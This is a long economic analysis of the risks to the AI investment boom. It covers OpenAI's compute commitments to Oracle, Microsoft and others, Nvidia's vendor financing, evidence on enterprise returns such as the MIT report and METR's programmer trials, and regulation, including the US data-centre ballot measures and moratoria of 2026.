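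In January, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to the wider economy and financial system appeared moderate, but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. That judgement is almost a year old, and companies have borrowed a great deal since. However, the European Central Bank's (ECB) evidence on European banks is fairly reassuring. By June they had committed only €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The ECB is more concerned about investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system.

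### What OpenAI has promised to buy

OpenAI has promised five suppliers up to $730 billion for computing capacity, more than 14 times its annualised revenue. The table's figures come from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an analysis on the German investor site AktienCheck. The table's last column shows how the suppliers' share prices moved on 4 December in response to the news that OpenAI was behind its revenue target.

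| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment, up to | Maximum share of supplier's backlog | Shares on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300bn | 45% | −9.4% |
| Microsoft | $250bn | 37% | −3.7% |
| Amazon | $138bn | 24% (cloud business) | −1.7% |
| CoreWeave | $22bn | 17% | −12.2% |
| Cerebras | $20bn | – | −17.7% |

Many of these amounts are upper limits rather than guaranteed payments, and the contracts run for several years, so comparing them with one year's revenue is a little unfair. It is better to compare them with what OpenAI expects to earn over the same period. In July it told prospective partners that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It expected yearly revenue to rise from about $36 billion to $350 billion over those years, which requires average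 growth of 77 per cent a year.

Even if all of that growth happened, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in over the five years. In May it had forecast a gap of about $305 billion, so its projected finances had improved even though it planned to use more compute. Stan explains that partners are paying for much of the construction. That reduces the cash OpenAI needs but leaves the partners with more to lose if OpenAI doesn't grow as planned.

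Oracle has the most at stake. Its contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's entire current annualised revenue. Oracle has run up debts of about $167 billion, including leases, to build the data centres. Its credit rating is one step above "junk", and many funds may not hold bonds rated junk. In a regulatory filing in June, Oracle acknowledged that its investments in data centres might never pay for themselves, as ServerNews' *Oracle признала, что может прогореть на ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weaker evidence of Oracle's exposure than its debts are.

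CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI, but its shares fell further than Oracle's on 4 December. It borrows heavily to buy chips and rent them out, so anything that lowers the price of computing capacity threatens its ability to repay. Cerebras, a much smaller company that designs AI chips, has a contract with OpenAI worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI has also lent it $1 billion.

### Nvidia as banker to its customers

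Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which uses its chips. It has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of rent on a data-centre campus that will house Nvidia chips for OpenAI. It owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to rent any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. In a speech in November, Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, described the general pattern, in which a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that commits to buying its products in return. Bentzien reports in *Vujcic* that the ECB now considers these arrangements a risk to the financial system.

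Nvidia has invested roughly $110 billion in other companies, equal to 24 per cent of a year's sales at its latest rate. Lucent's loans and guarantees to its customers in 2000 were a similar share of its sales. The comparison is only approximate, because not all of Nvidia's investments are in customers, and a company that sells shares to Nvidia doesn't have to pay the money back, so it can't default as Winstar did. Nvidia is also extremely profitable, whereas Lucent was already struggling by late 2000. However, the lease guarantee is much closer to what Lucent did, and it is almost as large as all of Nvidia's investments combined.

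Vendor financing also makes demand harder to measure. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, but no user has paid for anything. The ECB warns that circular financing obscures how much demand there really is. Most of Nvidia's sales can't have come from its own money, since its investments over several years add up to less than its latest quarter's revenue. But the customers Nvidia supports are often those that would find it hardest to borrow elsewhere, and their orders could disappear first.

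Chipmakers are now helping even their richest customers raise money. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers. Greater caution would reduce Nvidia's future losses but could also reduce orders from customers that relied on its help.

### If OpenAI missed its revenue plan

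If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its current rate throughout 2027, it would fall about $55 billion short of the company's forecast. OpenAI's plans already require it to raise an average of about $56 billion a year from investors and lenders. The shortfall would roughly double that amount, and OpenAI has just settled for a smaller funding round than it wanted.

OpenAI would probably start by dropping planned purchases that it has not firmly committed to. Its agreement to install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's chips is a non-binding letter of intent, and the terms of a similar agreement with Broadcom are not public. Of its large chip agreements, only the 6-gigawatt one with AMD is binding. Chipmakers could therefore lose many expected orders without OpenAI breaking a contract.

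OpenAI might then ask its cloud suppliers to accept less money or wait longer for it. If it used only half the capacity it had reserved from Oracle, Oracle would lose about $30 billion a year. Oracle would still owe interest to its bondholders and rent to its landlords, many of whom have borrowed from private lenders to build the sites. A downgrade to junk would force some funds to sell Oracle's bonds and make new loans more expensive. Oracle would have to cut spending, most easily by ordering fewer chips.

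If Oracle rented out its unused computers cheaply, CoreWeave's customers could demand lower prices when they renewed their contracts, while CoreWeave's debts stayed the same. Nvidia would have to rent whatever CoreWeave couldn't sell. It might also have to pay OpenAI's rent, which it has guaranteed, and write down its stake in OpenAI, just as its own sales were falling. Microsoft, which owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, would lose business and part of its investment.

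Lenders to these companies may be less diversified than they think. A pension fund could own technology shares, bonds from an insurance company and a stake in a property fund, all of which depend on the same data centres. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a stress test of these connections. The test found that separate investments often shared the risk of weak AI demand, although conventional debt at the largest hyperscalers was still manageable and the situation was not a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

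This chain of losses could stop early. Oracle would rather accept smaller payments than bankrupt its most important customer. It might also find other tenants, since Anthropic has been paying high prices for capacity at short notice. If OpenAI lost revenue because its users moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more compute to serve them, and total demand for chips might hardly change.

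A slowdown across the whole industry would be much more dangerous than one at OpenAI alone, because every developer would have spare capacity and nobody would want Oracle's. Suppliers' shares fell together on 4 December, before investors could know whether the problem was limited to OpenAI. Lenders could make the same mistake and refuse credit to sound companies along with weak ones.

### Could the richest buyers keep spending?

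Hyperscalers don't depend on AI for most of their profits, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will repeat the telecoms crash. WorldCom and Global Crossing had little besides their networks, whereas Amazon has its shops and ordinary cloud services, Microsoft has office software, and Alphabet and Meta have advertising. LaC News24 reports that seven large technology companies, including these four, earned a combined $141.6 billion in the third quarter, 21 per cent more than a year earlier. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan". He expects Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Croucher writes that even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations.

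Bank of America's forecast supports Jassy. It predicts that hyperscalers will spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and have a free cash flow of minus $163 billion. That implies they would generate about $1 trillion in cash and need only 14 per cent of the money from elsewhere. Even if lenders refused them any more credit, they could still spend more than they did in 2026. This assumes that their cash flow grows as forecast, and it leaves out dividends and repayments of old debt. Some of the cash comes from renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would shrink if those developers ran into trouble.

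The other buyers, who account for 44 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, are less secure. Some have healthy businesses, but others depend on borrowed money or on Nvidia's support. If their purchases fell by half and hyperscalers' purchases didn't change, Nvidia's data-centre sales would drop by 22 per cent, a serious loss but much smaller than Lucent's or Nortel's.

Hyperscalers could also decide to spend less than they can afford. Carriers in 2000 had to keep building to attract investors, but Alphabet's investors may prefer it to stop. In October, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow and confirmed that its spending would rise significantly in 2027. Its shares fell more than 12 per cent on the next trading day. If the four companies held their 2027 spending at this year's level, none of them would be in financial danger, but their suppliers would receive about $270 billion less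 than if spending reached the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects.

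## Could disappointed customers cause a collapse?

Most companies that buy AI have yet to earn much from it, but there is little sign that they have stopped buying. In 2025 and 2026, disappointed customers mostly switched suppliers, limited their employees' use or chose cheaper models. Demand would collapse suddenly only if the heaviest spenders cut back at about the same time, and they are more likely to do that because they run short of money than because of poor results alone.

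### From disappointment to lost revenue

A company buying AI for the first time has to guess what it will be worth. It might pay for a year's subscription, try the product in one department and hope for savings before the contract ends. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, 45 per cent of technology chiefs wanted a return within a year, according to TechRadar's *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (2026). If the savings don't arrive, the company may decide not to renew when the contract ends, so suppliers can lose revenue many months after customers became unhappy.

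Whether cancellations cause a gradual decline or a collapse depends on their timing. Suppose 30 per cent of a supplier's customers decide not to renew their annual contracts. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, the supplier loses 2.5 per cent of its original revenue each month and may hardly notice while other customers are spending more. If every contract ends in December, it loses 30 per cent at once. In both cases, the remaining customers would have to spend 43 per cent more to make up the full loss.

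Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, and Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of its customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

It also matters which customers are disappointed, because the top 1 per cent of businesses on Ramp account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the top 1 per cent cut their spending by a quarter, the total would fall by 20 per cent, twice as much as if all the others halved theirs. Surveys that count every company equally are therefore a poor way to predict revenue.

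### The MIT report

The best-known evidence of disappointment is the claim that 95 per cent of organisations get no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Project NANDA. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

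The figure refers to AI tools built or adapted for a particular task. Sixty per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into use successfully. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. News reports that 95 per cent of pilots fail were wrong, because the 95 per cent includes organisations that never ran one. The paper encouraged the mistake by also calling the 5 per cent a share of pilots. General-purpose chatbots did much better. Fifty per cent of organisations had tried them and 40 per cent had put them into use.

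The MIT study defined success in two ways. Beside its chart, it counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success meant use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and it assessed returns six months after the pilot. The trade publication BigDATAwire objects that a pilot could be useful and still count as a failure because it hadn't produced a lasting gain in profit. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong* (Penn, 2025) criticises the six-month limit. The study's results support this criticism, since large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use.

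Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, complained that the report never explained how the 95 per cent was calculated, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Sanders points out that the sample was small and that NANDA builds infrastructure for AI agents. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't learn from their users, and recommends agents instead. It acknowledges that its sample may be unrepresentative, but not that NANDA stands to gain from this advice. The 95 per cent figure is too unreliable to use as an estimate of how many companies are losing money on AI.

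The interviews are more useful for understanding why customers were unhappy. One lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a tool that analysed contracts, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. Employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI accounts for work, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription. If preferences like the lawyer's are common, failed projects mainly hurt the sellers of specialised tools. Developers of general models keep their users, although someone paying $20 a month brings in far less than a company with a $50,000 contract.

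### Developers who felt faster

Satisfied customers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. An employer who relied on their opinion would have had reason to keep paying for a tool that slowed their work.

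The tools have since improved. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original programmers' time by 18 per cent and the new recruits' by 4 per cent, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

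In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR doubts the highest answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but this assumes that code written with AI is as good, line for line, as older code. Others at METR disagree with the estimate.

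Programmers' attachment to AI protects demand, however much they actually gain from using it. The typical respondent to METR's survey claimed they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but some programmers turn down paid work because it means coding without AI, and they are unlikely to ask their employers to cancel the tools.

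However, some problems with AI-written code may appear only later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 the developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The cost of maintaining expert systems similarly surprised the companies that bought them in the 1980s. Because so much AI spending goes on programming, delayed disappointment with AI coding would be more dangerous than the failed pilots in the MIT report.

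### Low returns and growing budgets

Larger surveys have also found that only a minority of companies can point to a substantial return, and many of the same companies plan to spend more. The table compares six surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's results, and the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published its own survey of business leaders. The other four come from Maruccia's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*, ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI*, NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* (2026) and TechRadar.

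| Survey | Respondents | Results so far | Spending plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teneo, October–November 2025 | More than 350 executives at firms with revenue of at least $1bn | Fewer than half of projects had paid off | 68% of chief executives would spend more |
| PwC, published January 2026 | Chief executives | 56% saw no significant financial benefit | – |
| Gartner, January–April 2026 | 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50m | 22% of organisations had successfully scaled up AI | 85% of department heads would spend more |
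| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | 37% saw some contribution to profit | 60% expected to invest more |
| Gartner, May–July 2026 | 2,002 technology executives | 13% saw significant value | – |
| Forrester, 2026 | People responsible for AI decisions | 22% saw higher earnings | Most technology leaders expected bigger budgets |

The percentages aren't comparable, because "some contribution to profit" is a much easier test than "significant value". McKinsey's trend is more useful than any single figure. The share of respondents who saw a contribution to profit was about the same as in 2025, even though more companies were using AI widely. Yet 80 per cent thought AI had made them personally more productive.

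Companies keep paying for AI partly because it costs most of them very little. In the sample described in the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, less than a tenth of one per cent of such a firm's revenue. Finance chiefs in that survey credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025. Even if the real gain was several times smaller, AI would still have been worth the money for many firms.

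Companies also remain optimistic after being wrong. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 per cent reported that it had, but 39 per cent expected it to in the year ahead. Some companies may not know that they are getting a poor return on AI. Gartner found that about 11 per cent of organisations didn't know what their departments had spent on it in 2025.

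Stated plans are weak evidence of future demand, though. Gartner's and McKinsey's respondents said before the summer of 2026 that they planned to spend more, but by the autumn AI spending on Ramp had almost stopped growing.

### Spending limits and cheaper models

Customers have mostly responded to high costs by rationing AI. Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Uber's chief operating officer saw no proven link yet between heavy AI use and useful products for customers, and the company then capped employees' spending. The consulting firm Accenture told its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDFs into slides.

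ITPro's *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (2026) traces much of this overspending to companies encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible, sometimes with leaderboards. Such demand is fragile because a company can end it by changing its incentives, without losing any useful work. Nobody has measured how much of the growth in early 2026 came from this practice.

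It is also unclear how many companies have cut back. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89 per cent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. That figure includes companies that only redesigned their plans, and Cloudera sells software for managing data and AI. McKinsey's finding that 20 per cent had limited their use because of operating costs is a better guide. The companies that profited most from AI were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents for this reason, so customers that set limits are often heavy users rather than customers about to leave.

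Other companies have made cheaper models the default for their staff. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that frontier models' share of token use on Ramp fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent. Few customers have left the established developers altogether, since only 6.4 per cent of the businesses that buy AI use open-source models. A customer who moves to a cheaper model from the same developer pays less but may use AI just as much.

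The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention in September 2026 at about 900 per cent. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even though some had left. But the measure can hide a recent decline. If a customer's monthly spending rose from $100 to $1,000 by July and then fell to $900 in September, retention would still be 900 per cent.

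Spending per employee also rose on Ramp. The typical firm among the top 1 per cent went from spending $7,401 a month per employee in Ramp's summer report, according to TechInformed, to about $10,200 in October. The median firm's spending rose from $12 to $16.32. Much of the increase probably came in July, before total spending levelled off, but neither the top firms nor the median firm appears to have made large cuts.

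### August 2025

Customers had several reasons to lose faith in AI in the summer of 2025. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI fell from 42.5 to 42 per cent in June, its first fall since the start of 2023. *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* (Holmes) suggests that companies were looking for cheaper options. In July METR published its finding that AI slowed programmers down. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes how many technology shares fell sharply two weeks after the release, when investors read about the MIT report.

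Revenue then grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from just over $5 billion in August 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time*) to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was about $25 billion by early 2026, although outside estimates collected by Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, had put it at $15–20 billion by the end of 2025. The share of businesses on Ramp paying for AI had risen to more than half by October 2026, though part of that rise may reflect a change of method that Ramp announced in June in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

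Most of the new money seems to have gone to coding agents, which were only a small part of what had disappointed people in August. The MIT report was mainly about custom tools for departments such as sales and marketing. METR's programmers used early-2025 models, mostly through a code editor, and better agents followed within months. Companies whose pilots had failed could therefore stay disappointed while software companies spent enough to make revenue rise sharply.

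Unhappy customers could also go to a competitor. In April 2026 the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for OpenAI's products fell by 2.9 percentage points to 32.3 per cent, while Anthropic's rose by 3.8 points to 34.4 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). But that summer OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic. Zvi notes that people disliked several of Anthropic's models.

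Investors regained confidence quickly in 2025. Anthropic had planned to raise $5 billion but raised $13 billion in early September, less than two weeks after the sell-off. The slump of 2026 has lasted longer, and customers' bills are much larger than in 2025. A finance department that ignored a few thousand dollars of chatbot subscriptions then will look more closely at a budget that ran out in April. The events of August 2025 are good evidence that bad publicity and one weak model don't cause a collapse, but weaker evidence of how customers would react to poor results at today's level of spending.

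### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner's "hype cycle" is a curve on which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. ITPro quotes Gartner's definition of the trough as a period when "interest wanes as experiments and implementations fail to deliver". By January 2026 Gartner had placed generative AI in the trough.

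If falling into the trough meant falling sales, Gartner was wrong. In the six months that followed, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been in the first half of 2025, and 85 per cent of the department heads in Gartner's survey planned to spend more. If the curve describes expectations rather than sales, it gives no reason to expect a collapse in demand, because expectations can fall a long way while customers buy more.

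Many technologies don't follow the curve. The Economist estimated in August 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Among the AI products of the 1980s, rule-based programs survived under other names, but Lisp machines did not.

The shape of the curve is also easy to find in hindsight, because almost every successful technology has had a bad year. Gartner's curve doesn't specify how deep the trough will be or how long it will last, and a supplier with large debts needs to know both.

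### What could make customers leave together?

Many companies could reconsider their spending at once because they set budgets annually. Companies that overspent in 2026 are likely to set firmer limits for 2027, and many of these will take effect in January. Forrester's survey suggests that technology budgets will still grow, though only 53 per cent of technology leaders expect theirs to grow faster than inflation. Stricter budgets would probably slow the growth in spending rather than reduce spending.

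A large price rise would affect all of a developer's customers at once. Prices have recently been falling, and an index cited by ITPro went from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to $0.95 in late October. If developers later raised prices to cover their costs, many customers could switch to open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Forrester considers these good enough for the kinds of work that use the most tokens, such as processing documents and answering customers' questions. Developers could then lose a great deal of revenue even if companies used AI as much as before.

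Customers might also leave all at once if every leading model had the same serious fault. A fault in one developer's models would mostly benefit its rivals, as Anthropic's difficulties in the summer of 2026 apparently did. The most plausible case of a shared fault is that software companies come to believe AI-written code costs more to maintain than it saves. That could happen, given the figures from Faros AI, but programmers are reluctant to work without AI, which suggests that few of them believe it yet.

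A recession would put pressure on every customer's budget, whatever they thought of AI. Some would buy more AI to save on wages, and 58 per cent of the technology chiefs in Gartner's mid-2026 survey were already under greater pressure to use it to cut costs. But managers who couldn't show a return would find it hard to defend their AI budgets. Disappointment is more dangerous in a recession than in a boom because companies that have to cut spending start with what has disappointed them.

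Many of the heaviest spenders on AI rely on investors' money, so a long fall in AI shares could force them to cut back at the same time, even without a recession and even if they are happy with the results. If the top 1 per cent of businesses on Ramp cut their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic by a quarter within a year and nobody else spent more, total spending on the two companies by businesses on Ramp would fall by 20 per cent.

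## Could regulation or public opposition cause a collapse?

No rule now in force looks strong enough to make buyers suddenly spend less on AI. Public opposition is strongest in the United States, where voters object mainly to data centres. Limits on data centres make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which can still hurt chipmakers and indebted cloud companies, whose investors are counting on rapid construction. Similarly, orders for American nuclear reactors had almost stopped before the 1979 accident that people usually blame for the industry's decline.

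### Less demand or less supply

Some rules reduce demand directly. A ban stops people from using a product, and liability makes it more expensive to use. Suppose a firm expects AI to make one mistake in every thousand tasks, and each mistake costs $2,000 in court. That adds an average of $2 to the cost of each task. The firm will keep using AI where it saves $5 a task and stop where it saves $1. Liability therefore tends to remove the least valuable uses first. Demand would fall suddenly only if something changed for everyone at once, such as insurers refusing to cover AI's mistakes.

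Other rules reduce supply by limiting data centres, chips or the training of new models. If compute becomes scarcer while demand stays the same, the owners of compute can raise prices until some customers stop buying. In October, businesses on Ramp spent almost the same amount on AI even though token prices had fallen by 21 per cent. If customers respond to price rises in the same way, a 10 per cent cut in supply would raise prices by about 11 per cent and leave total spending unchanged.

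If regulation or public opposition stopped the construction of new data centres, owners of existing ones could charge more. Chipmakers would still lose sales, because they sell equipment for new data centres.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

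The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block to test how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of their software. But only about 2.4 per cent of these users published one on a typical day, and broader measures of their work showed no clear change. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can get round a block by hiding a user's location.

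The same economists reached a different result with more data. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. For at least the first two days of the block, less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to be active on a given day, perhaps because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's errors.

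Four days is too short to show the full effect on a software project. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that Italy's block on ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' productivity by 6.4 per cent. That average includes people who never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of them used it, each ChatGPT user's output must have dropped by about a third. That seems too much for a chatbot of early 2023, so the true effect was probably smaller.

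None of these studies measured how the block affected spending on AI. The block closed one product in one country for a month, while GitHub's AI coding tool remained available, so many programmers could switch. Companies rely on AI far more in 2026, so a similar block would disrupt their work more, but they would also try harder to get round it. To cause a collapse in demand, regulators would have to block most of the leading models in several large markets and keep them blocked.

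### Copyright and the EU's new powers

Copyright law has cost developers money without taking their products away from customers. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The settlement equalled more than a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, but about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

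A loss at trial could have cost far more, over $70 billion, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant knowingly copied. A developer with a bill that size might go bankrupt or have to raise its prices, but its customers would still want AI and could buy it from a competitor. A ruling that training itself infringes copyright would be more dangerous because it would apply to every developer.

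Customers face little of this risk because the largest developers promise to cover their business customers' legal costs if someone sues over copyright in a model's output. The promise makes AI easier to sell, but it concentrates the risk on companies that already have huge bills for compute.

The European Union's AI Act could affect sales more directly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which expects revenue of $35 billion this year, the maximum would be roughly $1 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That could immediately end the developer's European sales of the model, but its customers could move to a rival. Total demand would fall substantially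 only if the Commission acted against several leading developers at once.

### Export controls

American export controls reduce both the supply of chips to Chinese AI developers and the demand for American chips. The US government first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia had earned about 13 per cent of its revenue in China the year before, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell.

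Yet Nvidia's revenue that quarter was 69 per cent higher than a year earlier, because other customers were buying chips as fast as it could supply them. The government allowed H20 sales again that summer. A regulator that closes a market during a shortage does little lasting damage to the supplier, but during a glut Nvidia would have nobody else to sell the chips to.

Scarce chips may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use less compute. In January 2025 investors learned how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model that competed with the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Observers disagree about how much the controls contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency, since every developer wants lower costs. If they did contribute, controls meant to restrict China's supply of chips also led investors to doubt worldwide demand for them.

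### The votes against data centres

Americans were blocking data centres well before the elections of November 2026. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch. The industry's spending nonetheless grew rapidly over the following year. More than half of the affected projects were delayed rather than blocked, and a developer that loses one site can often find another.

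States then began to act. In July 2026 New York paused new permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Maine's governor had vetoed a similar freeze in April. Texas, the largest market for new data centres, began an audit of requests to connect to its grid in August and froze environmental permits in September. Oregon extended its own freeze in October.

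On 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Other counts put the number of measures at about 45. Some of the successful measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days, so Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the result when it describes them all as bans or halts. But at least 17 were outright bans on large data centres, according to Rike and Buchanan's *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (2026).

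The opposition is broad. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) found that median support for the limits was roughly 77 per cent both in counties that voted for Donald Trump and in those that voted for Kamala Harris. It also cites polls in which support for a nearby data centre fell from 43 to 21 per cent in a year. In an exit poll quoted in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These voters may have been worried about data centres, AI or both, so the poll doesn't show that they want to use AI less.

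The new governors matter more than the local measures. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects Texans. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) stresses that these governors want pauses and new rules rather than permanent bans. Hinojosa will need a deal with Republicans, who control the Texas Senate, to write the rules that would end the pause.

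### How much computing capacity is at risk?

Estimates of the damage vary widely because they count different things. Two days before the vote, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reported that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states was already under construction, but most of the capacity due in 2028 was not. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, estimated on 5 November that at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres would never open. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) is far less alarming.

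| Estimate | Published | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkin and colleagues | 1 November | Capacity planned for 2028 in states where a candidate wanted a pause | About 30 GW |
| Thomas | 4 November | All planned capacity in the nine states with governors who favour a pause | 158.6 GW |
| Ives, quoted by Oreskovic | 5 November | Planned AI data centres that will never open | At least 10% |
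| Rystad Energy | 21 November | Capacity that a new Texas pause would delay until later | About 3 GW |

The last estimate is the best guide to what would happen, because it came out after Texas lifted its first freeze on 17 November and leaves out speculative projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Rystad Energy expects companies to add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030, so a delay of 3 gigawatts would affect less than 3 per cent of that capacity. Only 16 per cent of the expected capacity still needs approval. Ordinary construction delays are a bigger problem, since they will push nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

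The forecast could be too optimistic about how soon officials will let projects proceed. If they took six to eight months to approve projects after a pause, instead of two, the delayed capacity would grow to about 7 gigawatts. If states extended their pauses by a year, it would exceed 10 gigawatts, and the country would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177.

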